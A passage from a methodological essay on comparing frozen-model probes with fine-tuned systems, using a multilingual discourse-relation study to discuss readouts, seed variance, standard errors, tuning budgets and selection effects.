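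The attention scores suggest how the repair happens. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa using its first token, that token's attention in the last three layers spread over more of the sentence. The attention changed much less when they used the average of the tokens instead. Three layers are a quarter of a 12-layer network, the same share that Turk and colleagues had to unfreeze in XLM-RoBERTa-base to recover most of its accuracy. This fits the idea that the top layers mostly had to learn to collect information in the first token.

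Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) probed seven frozen models on discourse tasks in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*. They used the first token's representation for BERT and ALBERT and averaged token representations for the other five. RoBERTa was one of the two best models overall, which would be surprising if encoders of its type were poor at discourse. However, they used the English RoBERTa, and their probes' learning rate was more than 30 times higher than the one Turk and colleagues used.

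Next-sentence prediction makes the first token a good readout only for some tasks. *XTREME* (2020) compares readouts for finding a sentence's translation in another language, without fine-tuning. The first token did relatively badly, and for mBERT the averages from the middle layers worked better than those from the bottom or the top. mBERT's pretraining had prepared its first token for judging pairs of sentences, which is close to classifying discourse relations but not to matching translations.

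A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to which states it reads. *Lost in State Space* (2026) describes probes on a frozen Mamba model, a type of network that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Training became unstable at once when the states were not normalised before they reached the classifier. One probe gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences in a test of grammaticality, yet scored 69% because that answer was correct for 721 of them.

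### How much a better readout recovers

The cost of freezing can be split once more. Let P\*(A) be the score of the best probe that anyone has found for the frozen model:

F(A) − P(A) = [F(A) − P\*(A)] + [P\*(A) − P(A)]

The last bracket measures how much performance the original probe lost through its choice of readout and classifier, and the other measures how much fine-tuning gains over the best known use of the frozen states.

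Uddin and colleagues measured both parts on RoBERTa-large. Their probes all use logistic regression, a linear classifier, but take different inputs from the frozen network. The simplest reads the last layer for the plain text. The second adds a prompt such as "It was", followed by a blank, and reads the last layer at the blank, where the model would normally predict the missing word. The third reads the top 12 layers at the blank for 16 prompts. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

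| System | 11 datasets, 512 labels | 11 datasets, 8,192 labels | 6 other datasets, 512 labels | 6 other datasets, 8,192 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain text | 87.2 | 91.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Probe, one prompt | 90.1 | 92.5 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| Probe, 16 prompts and 12 layers | 92.5 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.2 | 94.7 | 70.2 | 74.3 |

On the first 11 datasets with 512 labels, the simplest probe trails full fine-tuning by six points, and the third probe trails it by less than one. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would credit fine-tuning with a gain that comes almost entirely from a better readout.

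On the other six datasets, the third probe is 2.8 points behind with 512 labels and still 2.1 behind with 8,192. Uddin and colleagues developed their prompts and methods on the first 11 datasets, sometimes while looking at the test results, so the six held-out datasets are a cleaner check. They are also harder, since most have five to 14 classes, while most of the first 11 have only two. Either difference could explain why the readout recovers less on these six.

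Uddin and colleagues also built a more elaborate frozen system, which combines many classifiers with the model's own predictions for the blank. With 512 labels, it scored about half a point higher than full fine-tuning on both groups of datasets. But when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large through a prompt as well, this stronger reference beat the frozen system by 1.3 points on the held-out datasets with 8,192 labels. They suspect the remaining gap arises because fine-tuning adapts the states themselves, but they did not test this directly. F(A) and P(A) both rise with the effort researchers put into them, so neither is a fixed property of a model.

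With very few labels, a frozen model can outperform a fine-tuned one. When each class had only 16 training examples, the elaborate frozen system averaged 90.0% on the first 11 datasets, while full fine-tuning averaged 84.7%. In such cases, a reference system fine-tuned from the same model is not an upper bound on the frozen system's performance.

The choice of readout matters much less when the network is trained along with it. Turk and colleagues' final system adds LoRA corrections to XLM-RoBERTa-large and encodes the two spans separately. Its classifier receives the two first-token states, their difference and their product. Leaving out the difference and the product lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 67.5% to 67.2%. In comparison, the probe on the frozen Aya-23-35B lost 4.0 points when the mean attention score replaced the maximum.

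A change of readout can also affect a comparison between models. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests 30 image networks on detecting attempts to fool face-recognition systems. It applies both a linear probe and LoRA to every network, so each has a same-model reference. But the probes read a single summary token in some model families and an average over the image in others. Differences between the families' frozen scores therefore reflect both the network and the readout, as they do for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa if the first-token explanation is right.

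### One encoder with two very different scores

Turk and colleagues got 65.4% from a pooled XLM-RoBERTa-base. This is a further sign that Eichin and colleagues' 47.9% is low for this encoder, although the two scores are not directly comparable.

| | Turk and colleagues (65.4%) | Eichin and colleagues (47.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 2025 edition, without texts that need a subscription | 2023 edition, 26 datasets |
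| Labels | The competition's 17 | The researchers' own 17 |
| Evaluation data | Development set, also used to decide when to stop training | Test sets |
| Average | Over all pairs | Over datasets |
| Input | The two spans | The two spans, possibly with direction marks and features |

The two label sets divide the relations differently. For example, the competition separates contrast from concession, while Eichin and colleagues put both in the class "adversative". It is hard to guess which set is easier overall.

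The effect of averaging is easier to estimate. English makes up 51% of the development pairs in the 2025 data, and XLM-RoBERTa-base does better on English than on most other languages, so its score falls from 65.4% to 60.0% if each of the 16 languages counts equally. Turk and colleagues' final system shows a similar drop, from 67.5% over the development pairs to 63.5% in the competition organisers' average over the test datasets, some of which it had not trained on.

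Basque and Thai allow a closer comparison because each has a single dataset in both studies. On Basque, XLM-RoBERTa-base scored 52.4% in the newer study and 36.0% in the older one. On Thai, it scored 96.0% and 90.6%. Averaging cannot explain these differences, but the labels and the choice of development or test data might.

If the pooled reference kept DisCoDisCo's direction marks, its input should have given it an advantage. Turk and colleagues reached 65.4% with the spans in their natural order and no information about direction. When they reordered the spans to convey direction, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the encoder. Reordering may lower accuracy because it hides which span came first in the text. Metheniti and colleagues tested direction marks that leave the order intact, and these raised accuracy.

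The lack of next-sentence prediction is also a poor explanation for the 47.9%. It could have hurt DisCoDisCo when Eichin and colleagues replaced its BERT models with XLM-RoBERTa-base, but Turk and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on this much pooled data more than makes up for the disadvantage.

### Size, languages and reading direction

Even if both systems are well tuned and have good readouts, F(B) − F(A) still reflects every difference between the two networks. In the discourse study, the most obvious difference is size. In Turk and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after full fine-tuning rose by only two points from mBERT (179 million parameters) to XLM-RoBERTa-large (550 million). Eichin and colleagues' probes gained more from size, but over a much wider range. Their score rose from 42.0% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 56.9% for the largest (73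 billion).

However, using a larger model does not make up for missing labels. Turk and colleagues also gave samples of the development data to Claude Opus 4.0, a large language model from 2025, with written instructions but no training. It scored 40.9%, well below the frozen mBERT with its trained classifier, and adding four worked examples to the instructions did not help. A model cannot follow the annotators' conventions if it has not seen enough examples of them, so its score without training is not a substitute for F(A).

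The languages in the pretraining data matter too. In *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, Kurfalı and Östling (2021) fine-tuned seven encoders, despite the paper's title. They trained each one in a single language, usually English, and tested it in others. Averaged over five tasks, the drop in performance from changing languages ranged from 15.6% for XLM-RoBERTa-large to 35.0% for a compressed version of mBERT. Compression had done damage that did not show up in tests in the training language. The difference between two fine-tuned encoders can therefore be small in English and large in other languages.

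Aya-23-35B's developers list 11 of the study's 13 languages as supported. The other two, Basque and Thai, were both in XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining data. Missing pretraining data may therefore have contributed, along with the connectives in the Thai data, to the Aya probe's loss to the pooled reference on Thai. It may also help explain why the probe leads by only 3.3 points on Basque. Neither effect would be a result of freezing the model.

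The networks also process text in different directions. Aya and the other 22 language models go from left to right, so the states of the first span contain nothing about the second, while XLM-RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of every token. GPT-2, the only purely left-to-right model in Koto and colleagues' experiments, performed poorly on discourse tasks, but it also differed from the others in its training task and data, so direction may not be the cause. A left-to-right model can also do well after fine-tuning, as DeDisCo did when it won the 2025 competition.

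Using a fine-tuned version of the probed model as the reference removes the differences in size, pretraining languages and reading direction. Researchers could start with Llama-3.2-1B, whose probe scored 46.3%, because it is small enough to fine-tune in full. They could use LoRA for Aya-23-35B. The fine-tuned versions should read the whole document up to the end of the second span, as the probed models did. Otherwise the difference in scores would reflect the missing context as well as the effect of freezing.

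## Repeated runs, tuning effort and the uncertainty of a gap

In Eichin and colleagues' study of discourse relations, the probe on Llama-3.2-3B averages 49.1% and the pooled reference system 47.9%. If someone repeated the whole experiment, both numbers would change, and the probe's 1.2-point lead might grow, vanish or reverse.

| Source of variation | What differs |
|---|---|
| Seed | The starting weights of new layers and the order of the training examples |
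| Test sample | The particular texts that ended up in the test set |
| Choice of datasets | The languages, genres and annotation projects in the average |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update |
| Choice of layer or model | The internal states that the probe reads |

Differences in seeds, test texts and datasets mostly add noise, which can favour either system, while the researcher's choices of hyperparameters, layers and models can bias the gap towards one system.

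### Why fine-tuned systems vary more

Repeated training runs of a linear probe usually give similar results because, with the standard loss and a penalty on large weights, exactly one set of weights gives the lowest loss on a given set of states. Every run that trains for long enough ends up close to those weights.

Fine-tuning does not lead every run to the same solution. The new classifier starts from random weights, and its first errors change the encoder. This changes the states the classifier takes as input and therefore its next errors, so small early differences between runs can grow.

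In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT many times with the same data and settings, and found that both the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples affected the results. In a 2021 paper, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow traced failed runs mainly to vanishing gradients, where the updates to the lower layers shrink to almost nothing and training stalls. Small learning rates and longer training made such failures much rarer.

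More recent measurements still show large differences between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from their average, across five seeds on standard English tasks. It was 4.3 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 3.6 for choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of the same recipe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

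Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used LoRA to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model, the largest in these measurements, to reason in Greek. They ran the same configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had written down five conclusions about which training data worked best, but withdrew them because the differences were smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds.

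A discourse classifier might vary less than this because it always outputs one of 17 labels and so cannot omit its answer. The Greek model had to write out its answers, and in its weakest run it left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true spread well. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

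Such measurements are scarce for large models because each run takes so much compute, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Probes take little enough compute that researchers can repeat the training many times. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds. The probes use the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers score them with a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily.

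A linear probe averaged over all tokens had an error of 6.4% with a typical seed and 6.1% with the best seed. A more complex probe, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, had an error of 7.6% with a typical seed and 2.2% with the best. A complex probe's score can therefore vary considerably between seeds even when the language model's states are frozen.

Eichin and colleagues' probes have a hidden layer, so their scores also depend on the seed. The researchers do not report the spread of the five runs behind each average, but their tables allow a rough estimate. They give a five-run average for each of the 23 probes twice, once in the main results and once in a comparison of readouts. The two averages typically differ by 0.45 points (the root mean square), and by 1.1 at most. If the second set comes from fresh runs with the same settings, the standard deviation of a single run is about

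0.45 × √(5/2) ≈ 0.7 points

If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the average of five runs would have a standard error of 0.7/√5, or about 0.3 points. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across many repeats of the whole measurement.

### Three standard errors

The right formula depends on what a researcher wants to generalise to. To find out whether the same gap would appear after retraining both systems, the researcher needs the spread between runs. If the probe has R_P runs with standard deviation s_P, and the fine-tuned system has R_F runs with standard deviation s_F, the standard error of the gap is

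SE(runs) = √(s_P²/R_P + s_F²/R_F)

The second standard error covers new texts of the same kind. Both systems usually find the same items easy, so the calculation should compare them item by item. A paired bootstrap does this in four steps:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the accuracy of both systems on this new set, and subtract one from the other.
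3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

When an average covers several datasets, the researcher draws separately from each dataset and then averages as before. Pairs from one document resemble each other, so drawing whole documents is safer than drawing single pairs.

The smaller Spanish dataset, with 159 test pairs, shows why the item-by-item predictions matter. The pooled reference got 74 pairs right, and the Llama-3.2-3B probe's average score corresponds to 101, a lead of 17 percentage points. If the probe got right everything that the reference did and 27 more pairs, the standard error of the lead is 3.0 points. If their correct answers overlapped as little as these totals allow, it is 7.4 points. The lead is more than twice the standard error either way, but a lead of 10 points would be convincing only in the first case. Researchers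 should release the item-by-item predictions, because the overlap can't be calculated from published accuracies.

The third standard error covers new datasets. Let d_k be the gap on dataset k, and s_d the standard deviation of these gaps over K datasets. Then

SE(datasets) = s_d/√K

### The gap of 1.2 points

Eichin and colleagues publish every system's accuracy on each of the 26 datasets, so anyone can calculate this standard error for the paper's comparisons. All figures below are in percentage points.

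| Comparison | Mean gap | Standard deviation over datasets | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B probe minus pooled reference | 1.2 | 7.9 | 1.6 | −2.0 to 4.4 |
| Aya-23-35B probe minus pooled reference | 10.3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.2 to 13.3 |
| Dataset-specific reference minus Aya-23-35B probe | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 5.2 to 9.8 |

The interval for the 1.2-point gap includes zero, so the 26 datasets do not show which system would do better on others like them. The gap also depends heavily on a few datasets. The probe leads by 15 to 17 points on French, the smaller Spanish dataset and the Turkish TED talks. Without these three, it would trail by 0.8 points on average. Leaving out only Thai, where it trails by 18.5 points, would raise its lead to 2.0.

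These intervals treat the datasets as a random sample of independent cases, which they are not. Seven are in English, for example, and three contain TED talks. If related datasets tend to have similar gaps, the 26 provide less evidence than 26 unrelated ones would, and the intervals should be wider. The two larger gaps are far enough from zero that somewhat wider intervals would still exclude it.

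### Five runs against one

The spread over datasets also misses some of the variation between runs. If the pooled reference's only run happened to score three points low on every dataset, all 26 gaps would shift by three points and their standard deviation would stay the same.

This matters less for the dataset-specific reference, which consists of many separately trained models. An unlucky run affects only one of them, so it lowers the average only slightly and adds to the spread across datasets. The interval of 5.2 to 9.8 points therefore covers most of that system's run-to-run variation, while the intervals for the pooled reference do not include the variation between its runs.

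Judging by the published scores, the pooled reference appears to have been run only once, which is too few runs to calculate a standard deviation. The table shows what different values of that standard deviation would mean for the 1.2-point gap, using 0.7 for the probe's standard deviation and counting only the variation between runs.

| Assumed standard deviation of the reference's runs | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
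|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (same as the probe) | 0.8 | −0.3 to 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.8 to 5.2 |
| 4.4 (same as the Greek model) | 4.4 | −7.4 to 9.8 |

Even in the most favourable row, the interval includes zero. With a standard deviation of 2.0 for the reference, raising the number of probe runs from five to 100 would reduce the standard error of the gap only from 2.02 to 2.00. Adding a second run of the reference instead would reduce it to about 1.45.

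Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that each system needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting that gap with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. For a gap of 1.2 points, each system needs about eight runs if σ is 0.7, and more than 280 if σ is 4.4. To detect their own largest effect, 6.3 points, they would have needed 11 runs of each configuration, which was more than they could run.

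They did establish that a second phase of training lowered accuracy. The drop was 6.9 points, which is less than the range between their three seeds, but the estimate drew on 15 separately trained models. A permutation test, which randomly reshuffles the models between the two groups, produced a gap this large only 0.08% of the time. An effect smaller than the spread of single runs can still be well supported if enough runs share it.

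The formula also assumes that runs scatter evenly around an average. The Greek results look more like two normal runs and one failure, and a failed run can score far below the rest. If the pooled reference's only run failed similarly, that would help explain why 47.9% is so low for its encoder. Retraining the reference with two or three more seeds would test this and take little compute, since the network is small.

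### Choosing the best model, layer or seed

The highest of many measured scores tends to overestimate the true score. Suppose a researcher probes 40 layers that would all reach exactly 60% on unlimited data, and tests them on 400 pairs. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or 2.4 points. The highest of 40 independent scores is on average 2.2 standard errors above the true value, so the best layer would appear to reach about 65%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. Testing a fine-tuned system only once does not inflate its score in this way.

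To keep the choice of layer from inflating the test accuracy, the researcher chooses the layer by its accuracy on the validation pairs, then runs only that layer's probe on the test pairs. Any luck that raised the layer's validation accuracy does not carry over to the test pairs.

In the results of Kramár and colleagues, choosing the seed with the lowest validation error instead of a typical seed reduced the test error by 0.8 points on average over ten probe designs. The median reduction was only 0.3 points, and for one design the test error rose. Choosing the seed with the lowest test error would have made the average reduction look like 2.1 points, but most of that improvement comes from using the test results to choose the seed.

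The same caution applies to their experiments on public datasets, where the best of 100 seeds scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than the median seed, depending on the design. They picked the best seed by its test score, so these figures are an upper limit on what a researcher could gain by choosing a seed without using test scores.

Choosing among many designs can also overfit the validation set. Kramár and colleagues had an automated system propose and test about 2,500 probe designs, keeping those that did best on validation data. They believe that a large early improvement came partly from lucky seeds, and the final designs improved less on the test data than on the validation data. Averaging results over several seeds for each candidate reduced the problem, but the test data still have to be kept out of the search.

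Eichin and colleagues probed 23 models and chose Aya-23-35B for further study because its probe scored highest. If all 23 models were equally good, the top score would be about 1.9 standard errors too high. Noise from seeds alone has a standard error of 0.3 points, which would make the top score 0.6 points too high. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the models clearly differ and the runner-up was 1.3 points behind. Aya's average was also 58.2% both times the researchers reported it. Choosing the top scorer therefore cannot explain much of Aya's 10.3-point lead, although both averages came from the same test pairs, which may happen to suit this model.

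Selection is a bigger concern for the 1.2-point gap. The Llama-3.2-3B probe has the lowest score of the 14 that beat the pooled reference, and Eichin and colleagues highlight it because it does so despite the model's small size. A probe that narrowly beats the reference is more likely to have done so by luck than one that beats it by more. In the second set of averages, the Llama-3.2-3B probe scored 48.6%, which cuts its lead to 0.7 points.

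Their main probes read all layers at once, so they did not choose a best layer for these headline scores. A readout that used both the mean and the maximum attention scores did slightly better, at 58.4% for Aya-23-35B, but they kept the maximum alone because its vectors were half as long.

Selection can favour the fine-tuned side as well. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) fine-tuned 25 models on six English tasks with six learning rates each. The test labels were not public, so they reported the highest of several scores on the development set. For the probes, they chose the best of seven classifiers on development data but reported its accuracy on a separate test set. This mismatch does little harm when predicting fine-tuning scores from probe scores, which was their aim, but subtracting the probe scores from the fine-tuning scores would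 unfairly favour fine-tuning.

They also fixed the seed at 42 for every fine-tuning run. This makes the runs easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much the results depend on the seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* tested the fairly common belief that 42 is an especially good seed, and found that no seed was consistently best across tasks.

### Unequal tuning

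A badly tuned baseline can create a gap much larger than any seed effect. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on the states of Gemma 2 9B with the same program as their larger probes. Its median AUC over 12 public datasets was 0.814. Ordinary logistic regression, also a linear classifier, had reached 0.944 in an earlier study of the same model.

They attribute the linear probe's shortfall to its training settings, because they had tuned the learning rate, batch size and penalty on large weights for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. The shortfall also varied widely between datasets. On a dataset about virtue ethics, the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.99. On technology news, the linear probe was slightly ahead, at 0.97 against 0.96, so checking the settings only on news articles would not have revealed the problem.

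The earlier study may have used a different layer or readout, which could explain part of the difference. But both classifiers are linear and use Gemma's frozen states as input, so the lower score is not evidence that the model lacks the information.

The paper's best designs had a median AUC of 0.975, 16 points above the badly tuned linear probe and 3 points above logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues report both baselines and use logistic regression to represent linear methods in their charts. If they had published only their own linear probe, the improvement from the new designs would have looked five times as large.

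A fine-tuned reference can have the same problem. Eichin and colleagues trained all the probes on all layers with one set of hyperparameters, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and at least 60 passes over the data. They report no hyperparameter search, so the probes seem to have had little tuning. They report neither the settings nor a search for the pooled reference, and the settings that suited the original single-dataset models may not suit a different encoder and a far larger training set.

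The loss function can also bias the comparison. The probes were trained with extra weight on errors for rare relations, which usually helps a classifier recognise those relations but somewhat lowers its overall accuracy. If the reference system was trained without such weights, comparing only accuracy would put the probes at a disadvantage. Also reporting a score averaged over the 17 labels would show whether this happened.

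### Equal search budgets

A researcher can tune both systems fairly by giving each the same number of trials. The range of settings should suit each method, since a new classifier usually needs a higher learning rate than a pretrained encoder. After choosing each system's best setting on validation data, the researcher retrains each system with several new seeds and tests those runs.

If probing and fine-tuning each get the same number of trials, fine-tuning uses more computing. Zhu and colleagues needed about 30 GPU hours for fine-tuning on their six tasks. Probing all 12 layers on seven tasks took 0.7 GPU hours to store the states and 1.3 hours on CPUs. With equal computing budgets, a researcher could therefore try many more probes than fine-tuning runs, which is a different comparison from allowing each method ten trials. Either budget is defensible if the researcher states it.

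Reporting accuracy as a function of budget avoids having to pick one. Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019. A researcher tries N settings and sorts their validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. The expected best score from n random trials is then

E(n) = Σᵢ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn with replacement. Suppose four settings of a probe score 56%, 57%, 57.5% and 58%, and four settings of a fine-tuned system score 40%, 48%, 60% and 66%.

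| Number of trials | Probe's expected best (%) | Fine-tuned system's expected best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| 4 | 57.8 | 63.3 |

The probe leads by 3.6 points after one trial and trails by 5.5 after four. These are validation scores, which partly reflect luck because they are also used to select the best trial, so the final comparison still needs test data.

Kramár and colleagues also compare whole procedures. They resample seeds to estimate how often one probe design would beat another on the test data if a researcher trained 100 seeds of each design and kept the seed with the lowest validation error for each. The design they selected beat both linear baselines in every resampled comparison. It beat the best design from the automated search 51% of the time, so they treat those two as equally good. But the resampling varies only the seeds, and a different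 set of test requests might show a difference between them.

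## What a win, a tie or a loss says about the model

Suppose a researcher has removed every distortion from a comparison, so that the probe and the fine-tuned system have the same text, labels and tuning budget, and each has been run several times. Suppose also that the correct label can be determined from the text, which is true of tense but not of a change someone makes inside the model. Any remaining gap then comes from the systems themselves, but it has several possible explanations.

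### The text sets the limit

A model computes its states from the text, so the states cannot carry more information about a label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues derive this from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing can lose information but never add it. With S for the text, f(S) for the states and T for the label,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two texts produce the same states, anyone with the states could in principle identify the text that produced them, so the states contain as much information as the text.

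Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each text produces a unique state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for standard left-to-right language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the starting weights are random, two different texts have zero probability of producing the same final state, and ordinary training preserves this. They also compared the states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested.

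One method recovers a text from a model's states. It tries one vocabulary token after another until one produces the observed state, then moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails on such states, "it is not because the information is missing". Their proof covers the states but not every summary of them. Eichin and colleagues' discourse probes receive only three maximum attention scores per head, which are not guaranteed to preserve the whole text.

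Information in this sense ignores how hard a property is to work out. The words of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" determine that the sentence is true, but a small network trained on nothing about Australia has no way to classify it correctly except by chance. A language model trained on text about the country may represent the sentence in a way that lets a linear probe classify it as true. Both networks received the same information from the sentence, but pretraining made its truth easy to extract from the language model's representation.

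When a probe beats a fine-tuned system and both read the same text, the result shows that the property was easier to extract from the states than from the text with the given labels. It does not show that the states contained extra information. In the discourse study, however, the language models also read the preceding document, so their states may have contained information that the two spans did not.

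### When the probe wins

A win supports the claim that pretraining made the property easy to read. It also shows that the states contain the property in a form this kind of probe can use. A loss can show this too, because the evidence is the probe's lead over its floors, such as word counts and a copy of the model with random weights. A probe that scores 70% when its best floor scores 40% has found something in the states, whether the fine-tuned system scores 60% or 80%.

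Training a probe on a copy of the model with random weights tests whether a win comes from pretraining. If that probe also beats the fine-tuned system, the win may only show that the fine-tuned system is weak. A control task with random labels can check whether the probe is simply good at memorising.

A probe's win over a fine-tuned version of the same model needs a different explanation. Fine-tuning that changes only the classifier is equivalent to training a probe on the final layer, so in principle a fine-tuned system should be able to do at least as well as that probe. Yet Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes scored higher than fine-tuned systems. The probe may have used a better layer, or the fine-tuned system may have overfitted a small training set.

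A researcher can separate these two explanations by adding more labels. If the lead shrinks as the labels increase, as it did for Uddin and colleagues' elaborate frozen system, it comes mostly from a shortage of labels. If the lead persists, the researcher can attach the fine-tuned system's classifier to the layer that the probe used.

### When the scores are level

If a researcher decides beforehand that differences of up to two points do not matter, a small gap counts as a tie only if its entire 95% interval lies between −2 and 2. The interval for the Llama-3.2-3B probe's lead over the pooled reference reaches 4.4, so that result is undecided.

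Even a well-established tie has several possible explanations. The frozen model's states may already have represented the property so clearly that fine-tuning could not improve on them. Both systems may have reached the limit set by wrong or ambiguous labels, or learned the same shortcut, such as relying on the word "because". Or both may have had too few labels to perform as well as they could.

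When two systems tie, comparing their mistakes shows whether they succeed on the same items. Suppose both score 80%. If they fail on the same items, at least one of them is right on 80% of the items. If their mistakes are independent, that figure rises to 96%, because each system gets some items right that the other misses.

If the two systems tie, shared mistakes suggest that the same obstacle limits both. Annotators can relabel a sample of the items both systems got wrong to see how many of the original labels were incorrect. To test whether the systems rely on a shortcut, a researcher can separately score the items that lack it. For discourse relations, these are the implicit relations, which have no connective. If one system scores higher on them, the connectives were obscuring a difference between the two. A learning curve would show whether either system was still improving when it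 had used all the labeled training data.

### When the probe loses

A loss does not show that the model is ignorant of the property. The table lists four possible causes and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The readout or layer is wrong | Train the same probe on other tokens, averages and layers | One of them closes most of the gap |
| The probe is too simple | Add a hidden layer and repeat the test with random labels | Accuracy rises much more on the real labels than on the random ones |
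| The probe has too few labels | Plot its learning curve | Accuracy is still rising at the largest training set |
| Fine-tuning built the feature from the labels | Train the same network from random weights | It comes close to the fine-tuned system |

These causes can occur together. In the discourse study, for example, a better readout might close part of the best probe's gap to the dataset-specific reference, and the labels might account for the rest.

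Good evidence that a model lacks information about a property would have to come from several tests. Probes of different kinds would have to fail on every layer, and the model would have to fail when prompted directly. Fine-tuning it would also have to take about as many labels as training a randomly initialized network. Even then, the results would show only that pretraining had not made the property easier to learn.

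### Does fine-tuning reveal or teach?

How much a probe's loss to a fine-tuned system matters depends partly on what fine-tuning does. If fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities from pretraining, the higher score is evidence that the pretrained model had abilities the probe missed. If it teaches new abilities, the higher score mostly reflects what the system learned from the labels.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly selects the form in which it uses them. The best argument for it is that adapting a model can take very few examples or trained parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which 1,000 examples turned a pretrained model into a strong follower of instructions.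 *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap, though so few parameters can hardly store a complex skill.

Studies of what changes inside the network support the same conclusion. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that when a model already had a relevant ability, fine-tuning produced a slightly altered version of it. Some abilities seemed to disappear after fine-tuning, but a little more training on pretraining data restored them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, and that forcing new facts into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more.

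Critics reply that if the abilities were already there, performance should level off after very little training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe work by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Lambert, who found that many tasks need substantial fine-tuning before performance levels off. The 2023 result also applies only to cases in which a relevant ability already existed, so it does not rule out that fine-tuning teaches new abilities in other cases.

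Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle the matter by measuring it. They define the complexity of a task, C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on it. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that may also use a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers built programs from compressed training examples, small sets of added weights and compressed prompts. They tested these programs on mathematics, translation and following instructions, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

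Their results also support the critics' view. Models that had only been pretrained could reach the same strong performance, but often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. One gigabyte is about a sixth of the size of a three-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, which is a lot to add if the ability was already present. After the developers trained the models further, far shorter programs were enough. That training may have made existing abilities accessible or added new ones, and the length of the later programs does not show which.

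The measure also counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A researcher might need a large dataset to find a short program. Low complexity therefore shows that a small change is enough, but not that someone could find that change with only a few labels.

Another approach counts what a model absorbs from its labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the online codelength of the training labels. They then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

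EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ\*)

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the label yᵢ before the model has trained on it, n is the number of labels and L_test(θ\*) is the average number of bits the finished model needs per test label. In the earlier invented example, the codelength was 548 bits for the probe and 790 for the fine-tuned system. Both finished systems would need about 458 bits to encode 1,600 new labels, so the probe absorbed about 90 bits and the fine-tuned system about 332.

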